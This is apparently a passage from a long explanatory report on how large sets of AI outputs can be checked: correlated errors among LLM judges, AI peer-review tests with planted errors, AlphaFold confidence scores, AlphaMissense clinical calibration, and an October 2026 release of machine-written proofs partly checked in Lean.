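| Leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Small models estimating quantities | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

The three leading judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their unanimous approval is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

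Models' errors overlap less in some tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models that checked whether AI agents' work met set criteria. On average, 16.1% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some models were stricter than others, so they made different errors. It is safest to measure the overlap on the kind of candidate that needs checking.

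A checker is more useful when it draws on evidence the generator didn't have. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) argues that a model's criticism of its own output may help locate errors but can't replace a check against a source, a test or an observation. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. Their system, SKEPTHICAL, has to retrieve and read the papers a manuscript cites. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. But it had no clear advantage in machine-learning papers, apparently because the other models already knew the literature.

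### Testing a filter before relying on it

A filter has to be tested on candidates already known to be valid or invalid. The share of candidates with planted errors that it rejects gives its true negative rate (TNR), and the share of valid candidates that it rejects gives its false negative rate (FNR).

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were mistakes in mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and they ranged from subtle to blatant. Each paper had four copies. Three usually contained four planted errors each, and the fourth had none added, to measure false alarms. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. False-positive rates were below 10% for most systems. The preprints were newer than the models' training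 data, so the models could not have remembered the originals.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a first set of planted errors that AI models caught so easily that it was useless as a test. The final set had 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some made by deleting important information. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, one of which removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A test that only inserted false statements would not have revealed this weakness.

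Even a difficult set of planted errors may not resemble a generator's mistakes. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. A better test would include some of the generator's own failures that experts or experiments have already identified.

Testing a filter on valid items matters as much as testing it on invalid ones. By the rule of three, a filter must accept about 60 known valid items with no rejections before the tester can be reasonably confident that it wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of valid items. These items should be unfamiliar to the filter and as varied as the candidates it will judge, because a crystal filter that accepts 60 famous minerals may still reject a valid but unusual compound.

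Auditing the rejected candidates is a poor substitute. In the example of 10,000 candidates, only 5 of the 9,410 rejected ones are valid, so a random sample of 300 would miss all five about 85% of the time.

The tester should then put the measured TNR and FNR into the review formula, using the base rate of the real set. A filter that is 95% right on both classes has a precision of 95% if half of the test items are valid, but 16% in a set where 1% are valid.

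Experts also need to judge a sample of the filter's objections to real work, because a test with planted errors can't show how many of its other objections are correct. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) describes a sample in which experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 errors an AI system had reported. Udell's own audits of 50 papers produced 1,105 possible errors, which experts had yet to judge as of August 2026.

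## Checking predicted protein structures and gene variants

Materials chemists have few known failures to test a filter on, but biologists have more. Two sets of AI predictions in biology are far larger than GNoME's list of crystals and have caused much less dispute.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts that shape from their order. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) runs with DeepMind, offers more than 260 million predicted structures. AlphaMissense, which DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold, scores 71 million possible changes to human proteins by how likely they are to cause disease.

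Nobody could check every item in either set. Determining one protein structure by experiment takes months to years. When DeepMind released its human predictions in 2021, only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Many of those entries covered only part of the protein.

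### Blind tests before the release

Biologists have tested structure predictions every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories that have determined a structure send details to the organisers before making it public. The organisers give competitors only the amino acid sequence, and independent assessors then score the predictions blind against the measured structure.

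Competitors usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and their targets are harder on average than randomly chosen, newly measured structures, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Because competitors haven't seen the answers, they can't tune their methods to match them. Nor can they drop the hard targets afterwards, as developers can when they design their own tests.

AlphaFold2, the version that produced the database's structures, entered the contest in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms (Å) in the position of a protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure, and the contest covered only 87 domains (sections of a protein that fold as a unit).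 The developers therefore also tested AlphaFold on structures that other scientists deposited after its training data ended. For 3,144 whole protein chains with no close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 Å.

DeepMind had these results before it released 200 million structures in 2022. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) review the 2024 round of the prediction contest, which had 101 targets, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. For most single proteins, the best predictions now match the measured structures to about within experimental error. In three cases an assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structure. Large proteins and complexes of several proteins remain harder to predict. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according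 to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

### A confidence score for every amino acid

A good average doesn't tell a biologist whether to trust one particular part of one protein. AlphaFold therefore attaches a score called pLDDT to every amino acid. It is a prediction of another score, the local distance difference test (LDDT), which requires a measured structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains the calculation. For pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure, LDDT takes the share of distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. If they are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the score is

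(50 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 77.5

During training, AlphaFold learned to estimate this number from its own internal calculations, so it can give a pLDDT for a protein whose structure nobody has measured. A pLDDT above 90 means very high confidence, 70 to 90 high, 50 to 70 low, and below 50 very low.

Because pLDDT covers only an amino acid's surroundings, a predicted structure can score above 90 almost everywhere and still have its domains in the wrong arrangement. A second score, the predicted aligned error (PAE), covers the arrangement. For each pair of amino acids, it estimates how far out of place one would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the other. When PAE is low within two domains but high between them, a biologist can use the shape of each domain but shouldn't rely on how they fit together. The database displays both scores with each structure (Bertoni, Tsenkov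 and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*).

Jumper and colleagues compared the confidence scores of 10,795 newer protein chains with their actual accuracy. The correlation was 0.76, and the best-fitting line was

actual LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 had an actual score of about 88.6 on average. The predicted scores were nearly unbiased, but their correlation with the actual scores was only 0.76, so the prediction for an individual protein could still be far off.

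### How often confident predictions are wrong

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) carried out the most detailed outside check in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. For the proteins they tested, AlphaFold's predictions were less accurate on average than the published models, though some scientists had suggested they might be more accurate. Crystallographers make the published models by fitting them into a map of where the electrons are in a protein crystal, which comes from an X-ray experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions and the published models with 102 good-quality maps that they had calculated without using the published models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the published models scored 0.86 on average and AlphaFold's predictions 0.56.

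The team also measured how far each amino acid in the predictions was from its position in the published model. For comparison, it did the same for pairs of published structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
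| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two kinds of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

One in ten of the positions predicted with the most confidence was off by more than the width of an atom. Some of that difference is probably real variation, since proteins flex and 5% of positions differ this much between two crystals of the same protein. An error of 1 or 2 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, but it could ruin an attempt to fit a drug molecule into a pocket in the protein.

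Drug design also depends on side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone. Among predicted side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% were positioned differently than in the published model, and 7% clearly conflicted with the experimental map. The error rate was also 7% among the 733 amino acids for which accuracy matters most, those that the original papers had mentioned by name, usually for their role in the protein.

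These proteins were unusually favourable to AlphaFold, with 86% of their amino acids scoring above 90. Weighting the table's rows by this sample's mix of scores gives about 13% off by more than 2 Å overall. Across all human proteins, only 36% of amino acids score above 90 and 42% score below 70, and the same calculation gives just over 40%. That isn't a true error rate, because many of the low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape to predict. Still, an accuracy figure for AlphaFold means little without the mix of confidence scores behind it.

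### How AlphaMissense labels variants

A missense variant is a change to one letter of DNA that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023) reports that an average person has more than 9,000 of them. Most are benign (harmless), but some are pathogenic and cause diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Of the 71 million possible missense variants, geneticists have seen about 4 million in people, and experts have classified only about 2% of those 4 million as benign or pathogenic.

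Because there were so few expert labels, Cheng, Novati and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaMissense by treating variants that are common in humans and closely related primates as benign, and variants that nobody had seen as pathogenic. *AlphaMissenseR*, a paper on software for exploring the predictions, calls these "weak labels". Many harmless variants are missing from the records only because nobody who carries them has had their DNA sequenced.

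AlphaMissense scores each variant from 0 to 1. Its developers chose cutoffs that gave 90% precision on ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their links to disease. *Adaptation of ACMG/AMP Guidelines for Clinical Classification of BMPR2 Variants* lists the cutoffs.

| Label | Score | Share of the 71 million | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely benign | Below 0.340 | 57% | 40 million |
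| Uncertain | 0.340 to 0.564 | 11% | 8 million |
| Likely pathogenic | Above 0.564 | 32% | 23 million |

The 90% doesn't carry over to a patient's genome, where the base rate is much lower than in an archive of suspicious variants. Suppose that half of the ClinVar variants in the test were pathogenic. A precision of 90% would then mean that pathogenic variants pass the cutoff nine times as often as benign ones. Clinical geneticists who calibrate such tools assume a base rate of 4.41%, which gives odds of 0.0441/0.9559, or 0.046. Passing the cutoff would raise the odds to

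0.046 × 9 ≈ 0.41

which is a probability of about 29%.

### From a score to points of evidence

Clinical laboratories classify variants under guidelines from two American professional bodies, which combine evidence from families, populations, experiments and computer predictions. In a newer version of the system, laboratories assign each piece of evidence points for or against pathogenicity: one for Supporting evidence, two for Moderate, four for Strong and eight for Very Strong. A variant needs six points to count as likely pathogenic and ten to count as pathogenic.

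In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) worked out how many points a prediction should receive. In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AlphaMissense. They took variants that ClinVar had classified by 2019. For each possible score, they estimated the probability that a variant with a similar score is pathogenic, adjusted to the 4.41% base rate. They repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used a cautious value from the resulting range. They then used the guidelines' definitions to convert the probabilities into points.

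| AlphaMissense score | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.070 or less | −3 |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | −2 |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | −1 |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | 0 |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | +1 |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | +2 |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | +3 |
| 0.990 or more | +4 |

A variant that scores 0.6 is "likely pathogenic" by the developers' cutoff but gets no points here. This is partly because a single cutoff groups a variant scoring 0.57 with one scoring 0.99, which is far more likely to be pathogenic.

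Each point multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Six points have to raise the probability from 4.41% to 90%, which is a rise in the odds from 0.046 to 9, so one point multiplies them by

(9 / 0.046)^(1/6) ≈ 2.4

One point therefore raises the probability to only about 10%, and four points raise it to about 61%. Even the highest AlphaMissense score leaves a variant two points short of "likely pathogenic", so a geneticist has to get the other two points from other evidence.

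The limit matters because strong predictions are common. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* applied earlier calibrated tools to the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one variant with Strong evidence per person. If a laboratory treated every such variant as a diagnosis, it would diagnose at least half of the participants from computational predictions alone.

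Bergquist and colleagues object to DeepMind's use of "likely pathogenic", because in the clinic the term implies several kinds of evidence. DeepMind gave the term a weaker meaning, as happened with "discovered" for crystals, though it did warn that the predictions were not designed for direct clinical use. In the calibration, AlphaMissense was at best modestly better than the four tools that clinics could already use.

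### Laboratory assays and circular evidence

Biologists can now test thousands of variants of one gene in a single experiment, called a multiplexed assay of variant effect. They typically grow cells carrying different variants together, under conditions that favour cells with a working protein. They sequence the DNA before and after to find which variants have become rarer, and those variants probably damage the protein. According to *Structural distance to the tRNA-synthetase binding interface predicts pathogenicity*, these assays cover only a small fraction of genes so far, and can miss pathogenic variants when laboratory conditions differ from those in the body.

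DeepMind compared AlphaMissense's predictions with assays of 25 proteins and found an average rank correlation near 0.5, the highest of the methods it tested. Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues independently compared AlphaMissense with 38 other predictors and also ranked it highest (*AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact*, 2023). A correlation of 0.5 is good for this task but far too low for the predictions to replace the assays.

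AlphaMissense's results look more impressive on ClinVar, where it scored a random pathogenic variant higher than a random benign one more than 90% of the time. But ClinVar is a less independent test than an assay. Some rival tools were tested on the same ClinVar variants they had been trained on, and DeepMind marked their results as probably too high. AlphaMissense avoided that direct overlap, but an indirect one remains. Experts often classify a variant as benign because it is common, and AlphaMissense was trained on labels that treated common variants as benign. Part of its agreement with the experts may reflect their shared use of population frequency.

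Experts also consult prediction tools when they classify variants, so a tool can be tested against classifications that similar tools influenced. Bergquist and colleagues' data came from 2019 and 2020, before AlphaMissense existed, which rules out its direct influence. That protection will weaken as clinics adopt AlphaMissense and add their classifications to ClinVar. Assays avoid this problem because a program's prediction doesn't affect whether the cells grow or die.

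Laboratories can also count the same evidence twice in one patient's diagnosis. In *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, 2,944 uncertain variants already had computer evidence, and AlphaMissense agreed with it for 75% of them. Adding points from both would overstate the strength of the evidence. Under the clinical recommendations, laboratories should therefore choose one tool in advance, which also prevents them from trying several and reporting the highest score.

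### Why these sets are easier to trust than a list of crystals

| | GNoME | AlphaFold | AlphaMissense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 381,000 stable crystals | More than 200 million structures | 71 million variants |
| Independent answers | 736 crystals that others had made, with no record of failures | Measured structures of about 100,000 different proteins | About 80,000 expert classifications, plus bulk assays |
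| Score for each item | A calculated energy | pLDDT and PAE | A number from 0 to 1 |
| What the score has been checked against | Mostly other calculations | New experimental structures | Classifications and assays |

The independent answers seem to matter most, because experts need them to tell how well a confidence score matches reality. AlphaMissense gave every variant a score from the start, but nobody knew how much weight a clinic should give a score of 0.6 until geneticists compared the scores with thousands of classified variants. Chemists could calibrate GNoME's energies in the same way if they had a large, unselected record of successful and failed syntheses.

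Large archives also improved the predictions themselves. In the 2024 CASP round, almost all predictions of RNA structures were poor unless a related structure was available to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Biologists therefore trust AlphaFold partly because it is right more often, and not only because its predictions are checked well.

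Users' habits also help. Crystallographers treat AlphaFold's output as "structural hypotheses", the term its developers used. An X-ray experiment loses some of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and a good starting model can restore it. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that crystallographers now use predictions as starting models, including in cases where every earlier model had failed. They then adjust the prediction to fit their data, so ordinary use of AlphaFold keeps testing its predictions. Google DeepMind also credits the confidence scores, which show researchers when to use another method.

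### Disordered regions, multiple shapes and rare variants

The archives are large but not representative, because crystallography works best on rigid proteins and many proteins have disordered regions with no fixed shape. AlphaFold usually shows these regions as loose strands with low confidence, which is a useful warning, but it sometimes predicts a helix that isn't there and gives it a high confidence score.

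Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, looked for such cases by examining how tightly each part of a structure packs together. In 15.8% of 23,393 predicted structures of human proteins, at least a tenth of the amino acids had a pLDDT of 70 or more but implausible packing. Most of these were in long, bent helices, which standard geometry checks missed because each small piece looks normal. The flagged structures are only suspected errors, because Sarti and Cazals had no complete set of correct labels to test their method against. Still, the result is a reason not to use pLDDT as the only filter, particularly as the same network produces both the structure and the score.

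Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, but a database entry usually shows only one. AlphaFold's standard predictions also leave out the drugs, metal ions and other molecules that can change a protein's shape. CASP's assessors found that predictions of alternative shapes were usually fairly inaccurate, though the 2024 round had few such targets. A high confidence score (pLDDT) may therefore be justified for the predicted shape even when a drug designer needs a different one.

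New kinds of prediction can also lack similar measured structures to compare them with. In September 2026 the database added thousands of predicted pairs of viral proteins, keeping only those with high confidence. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues sorted the surfaces where the proteins meet into 1,598 groups, of which 471 (29.5%) resembled no measured example. These may be the most interesting predictions in the set, but past accuracy is least useful for judging whether they are right.

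Rare variants are the hardest for AlphaMissense to judge and the ones clinics most need help with. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants*, a study of inherited eye diseases, notes that AlphaMissense tends to call rarer variants pathogenic. It also tends to flag harmless variants in well-structured parts of proteins and to miss harmful ones in disordered parts.

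AlphaMissense's performance also varies widely between genes. In *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure*, researchers tested variants of the gene IRF6 in zebrafish, and AlphaMissense classified 15 of the 18 harmless ones as pathogenic. With so few variants, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 96%, but even 59% would be too high for clinical use. *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* found 9 false alarms among 19 non-pathogenic variants in genes linked to a muscle disorder. For BMPR2, a gene linked to high blood pressure in the lungs, AlphaMissense agreed with experts on 12 of 15 variants, while three other tools each agreed on 5.

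Some of these errors come from assuming that a variant that damages a protein also causes disease. *Making sense of missense* gives the example of the gene CPA1, in which variants that give the protein a harmful new effect can cause pancreatitis, while those that stop it working are usually benign. AlphaMissense often classified the second kind as pathogenic. An assay that measured only whether the protein worked would produce the same error, so its agreement with AlphaMissense would not confirm that a variant causes disease.

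Calibrating each gene separately would help where there are enough known variants. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* reports that in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, scores of 0.75 or more were about seven times as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones. The general table gives no points for a score of 0.75. But few genes have been studied as thoroughly as BRCA1, and for most the general table is the best available.

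A prediction can also go out of date. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found that 631 of the 20,504 human entries (3%) no longer matched the current reference sequences. One protein's reference sequence had gained about 50 amino acids, which changed its predicted structure considerably. Confidence scores could not have revealed the mismatch, because the old prediction was for a different sequence. The database's managers updated it in late 2025, but Tsitsa and colleagues warn that copies in other resources may still be outdated, and that AlphaMissense's fixed table of scores is becoming outdated too.

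## Checking hundreds of machine-written proofs

Biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, but an unsolved mathematical problem has no known answer to compare with. A person has to judge the proof itself, unless it is written in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred proofs, and fewer than half had a Lean version. The release shows how much a computer check can establish and what people still have to check themselves.

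### The October 2026 release

OpenAI began training the model behind the release on 28 August. By 21 September it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company put 722 manuscripts in a public repository. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The success rate was therefore roughly

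372 / 4,000 ≈ 9%

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) describes the 372 as a mixture of full and partial solutions, so the share of problems fully solved is probably lower. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Many of the problems are well known. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) highlights manuscripts on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and on multiplying integers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. It also quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

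On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Of the 719 remaining manuscripts, 300 (42%) had a Lean proof of their main result.

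Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, because it counts only the fatal errors found in the first day, when hardly anyone had read the manuscripts. Some mistakes are not fatal, as OSVERIFY's review of 11 earlier OpenAI preprints showed.

The 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof are the expensive ones to check. If each needed a hundred hours, like the flawed 2004 proof about the Jacobian conjecture, reading them all once would take

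419 × 100 = 41,900 hours

or about 21 years of full-time work for one person. Many manuscripts will need less, and the work would fall to specialists in many fields, but the three dozen or more mathematicians who spoke to The Verge had reason to call the release overwhelming.

A random audit would take much less work. Reading 79 of the 419 manuscripts would be enough to estimate the share with a fatal error to within about 10 percentage points. Nobody appears to have published such an audit. The auditor should also record which manuscripts depend on which, because a single wrong sign invalidated three of them.

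### What a Lean check establishes

A computer can turn a Lean proof into a complete chain of elementary inferences. The proof's author, human or machine, writes most of it with tactics, commands that search for the steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. A sign error like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts would have made the check fail.

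noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about ten results that OpenAI published in August, describes what a reader should look for before accepting a Lean proof.

- **Extra axioms.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, uses three standard axioms. A proof can declare others, which means assuming something without proving it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on.
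- **Gaps.** The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, and everything built on it remains unproved.
- **Compiled shortcuts.** The tactic `native_decide` hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so the reader has to trust much more code than the kernel.

The main files for the August results passed on all three points. A program can do this checking in seconds, and a proof that passes is correct.

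A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The kernel only checks the proof against the formal statement, so it gives no warning if the translation is wrong. Lean's conventions make such errors easy. Dividing by zero gives zero, for example, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if both are natural numbers. A conjecture translated without allowing for these conventions may become trivially true or false.

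Colouring the plane gives a less obvious example. The problem is to find how few colours can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. One of OpenAI's manuscripts is about showing that five are not enough. The statement to prove is that, for every colouring *c* of the plane with five colours, there are points *x* and *y* with

|*x* − *y*| = 1 and *c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*)

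The obvious way to write the plane in Lean is ℝ × ℝ, the set of pairs of real numbers, but Mathlib measures distance there by the larger of the two coordinate differences instead of along a straight line. With that distance, four colours are enough to ensure that no two points one unit apart share a colour. One such colouring divides the plane into unit squares, each including only its left and lower edges, and colours them in a repeating two-by-two pattern. Two points in the same square are less than one unit apart, and two points in different squares of the same colour are more than one unit apart. Lean would accept a correct proof that four colours suffice, but the proof would be about the wrong distance. The ordinary plane has a different name in Mathlib, so a reader has to check which one the statement uses.

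Checking the statement is usually much quicker than checking the proof, and companies can make it quicker still by supplying a challenge file, a short file that contains the theorem without its proof. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), advice that a group of mathematicians published a week before the release, recommends including one with each formal proof. A program called Comparator checks that the long proof establishes exactly the theorem in the challenge file, so a person has to read only that file and the definitions it uses.

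If a specialist needs two hours per statement, confirming all 300 would take 600 hours, compared with 41,900 for reading the other 419 manuscripts. Two hours is a guess, and it will be too low in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions, because the specialist then has to check those as well.

### Evidential tiers for proofs

| Tier | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
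| Written argument | A person or model has set out a complete case in ordinary mathematical language | Whether every step works |
| Expert-read argument | A specialist has looked for a fatal gap and found none | Errors the specialist missed |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the original problem |
| Formal proof with a confirmed statement | The original problem has a correct solution | Whether the solution is new, and why it works |
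| Understood and usable result | People can explain the argument and apply it to other problems | How important it will turn out to be |

As with crystals, a result can skip tiers. Mathematicians understand and use most published theorems without any formal proof, and their long use is good evidence that the theorems are right. A machine-written result can have a formal proof before anyone has read the argument. All 722 manuscripts in the October release began as written arguments, and 300 of those still in the repository have a formal proof of the main result. Secondary theorems in the same manuscripts may not have one. Fortnow's list marks whole groups of related papers as having a Lean proof, so a marked group may include papers without one.

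Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't establish that the result is new. The August results all had Lean proofs, but experts who read the nearly 250 pages found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. That contradicted OpenAI's announcement, which described a decade without progress. The proofs were still correct, but it took someone who knew the literature to notice the uncredited ideas.

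An expert's reading is weaker evidence of correctness than many people assume. Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that First Proof, the test on research problems mentioned earlier, began with ten problems from working mathematicians and barred people from giving the models any mathematical help. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review. Experts thought at least five of the company's ten attempts were probably correct, but one that had first seemed correct turned out not to be, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, a machine-written summary. A reader who accepts one bad proof in six has still done useful work, but those six proofs are less safe to build on than proofs checked in Lean.

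### Screening 700 Erdős problems

A Google DeepMind project shows what experts have to check when there is no formal proof. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports running Aletheia, the company's proof-writing system, on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Erdős's questions. Aletheia's built-in checker, which works in ordinary language, discarded the attempts it found faulty and left 212 candidate solutions for human mathematicians to review.

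| Verdict | Candidate solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to judge | 12 |

Of the 13 successes, eight matched solutions already in the literature and five seemed to be new. Mathematicians read about 16 candidates for each problem they could mark as addressed, and about 42 for each apparently new solution. The filter saved them from reading 488 other attempts, but only 6.5% of the 200 candidates with a clear verdict were successes.

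Formal proofs would have removed the 137 flawed solutions, but they might not have removed the 50 that correctly answered the wrong question, because a faulty translation into Lean can preserve that mistake. Those 50 outnumbered the useful solutions by almost four to one. Many came from loosely worded problems that had a trivial answer when read literally. The figures come from an early-2026 system, and newer models solve far harder problems, but a better model can still answer a badly worded question literally.

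The eight solutions already in the literature show that "open" in a database means only that its keeper knows of no solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had instead found existing solutions. Such a literature search is still useful to anyone working on the problems. Feng and colleagues also warn that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without identifying the source, so failing to find an earlier paper doesn't prove that the idea is new.

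### The dispute over release

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) thought a company with hundreds of unchecked proofs should publish them, subject to conditions. The group formed after OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board and they chose to set up an independent, unpaid group instead. It now has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and advised companies to release significant results "as soon as possible". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works extensively with Lean, also favoured publishing without waiting for human checks.

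While a company keeps its solutions private, other people can spend months on problems it has already solved, and nobody outside the company can look for errors. If formalising a proof would delay its release too long, AGMAI advises publishing it with a clear label showing how much Lean has checked. The group's other conditions cover everything a reader needs besides the proof, and OpenAI met some better than others.

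| Advice to companies | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state which are formal | Lean proofs for 42% of manuscripts, with a general warning about the rest |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave statistics on attempted problems |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own, and said it was exploring alternatives |
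| Cite related work and write in the usual style of a paper | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Pay for people to understand the results, through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Declined, calling such tests important |

Publishing the number of attempts is an improvement on August, when OpenAI left it out. The last row drew the angriest response. The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the group's advice and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The advice does open with a request to stop, but most of it covers what companies should do if they carry on, including publishing what they find. OpenAI followed that part more closely than AHM's statement suggests.

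Henry Cohn had made a broader objection three weeks before the release, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). The title borrows a software term for a shortcut that saves time now but creates more work later. A company that publishes a correct but obscure proof gets the credit for an answer and leaves the community to work out what it means. Cohn argues that an answer without an explanation may be of little use even to someone who cares only about applications, because people who lack the relevant understanding often don't know which question to ask.

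The October manuscripts support Cohn's worry about who does the work. Later that month four mathematicians set up a public project, *oai-math-revised*, to rewrite them (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). They say the originals can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations, and they invite everyone from students to professors to help. AGMAI had asked companies to do as much of this work as their models could manage before publishing, since a model can easily search the literature and redraft a proof. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI themselves called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

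Cohn's argument is a better case for making companies finish and fund the work than for keeping the proofs private, because a proof is no easier to understand in a company's files than in a repository. It is harder to decide whether a company should release everything on the same day. Publishing in batches, by field, would have given specialists time to find the sign error before they faced hundreds of other papers, but AGMAI's call for speed is a reason not to wait.

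### Understanding as the new bottleneck

Terence Tao argues that understanding becomes scarce once models can supply correct proofs. In a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, published in August 2026 as "Mathematics in the Age of AI", he assumed that AI can do research mathematics and asked what mathematicians are trying to achieve (Forte Group, *Code Abundance and Cognitive Debt*). In September he joined 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in a declaration (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They describe solving problems as a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage that goal. Almost 5,000 mathematicians had signed the declaration within days (Goedecke, 2026, *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*).

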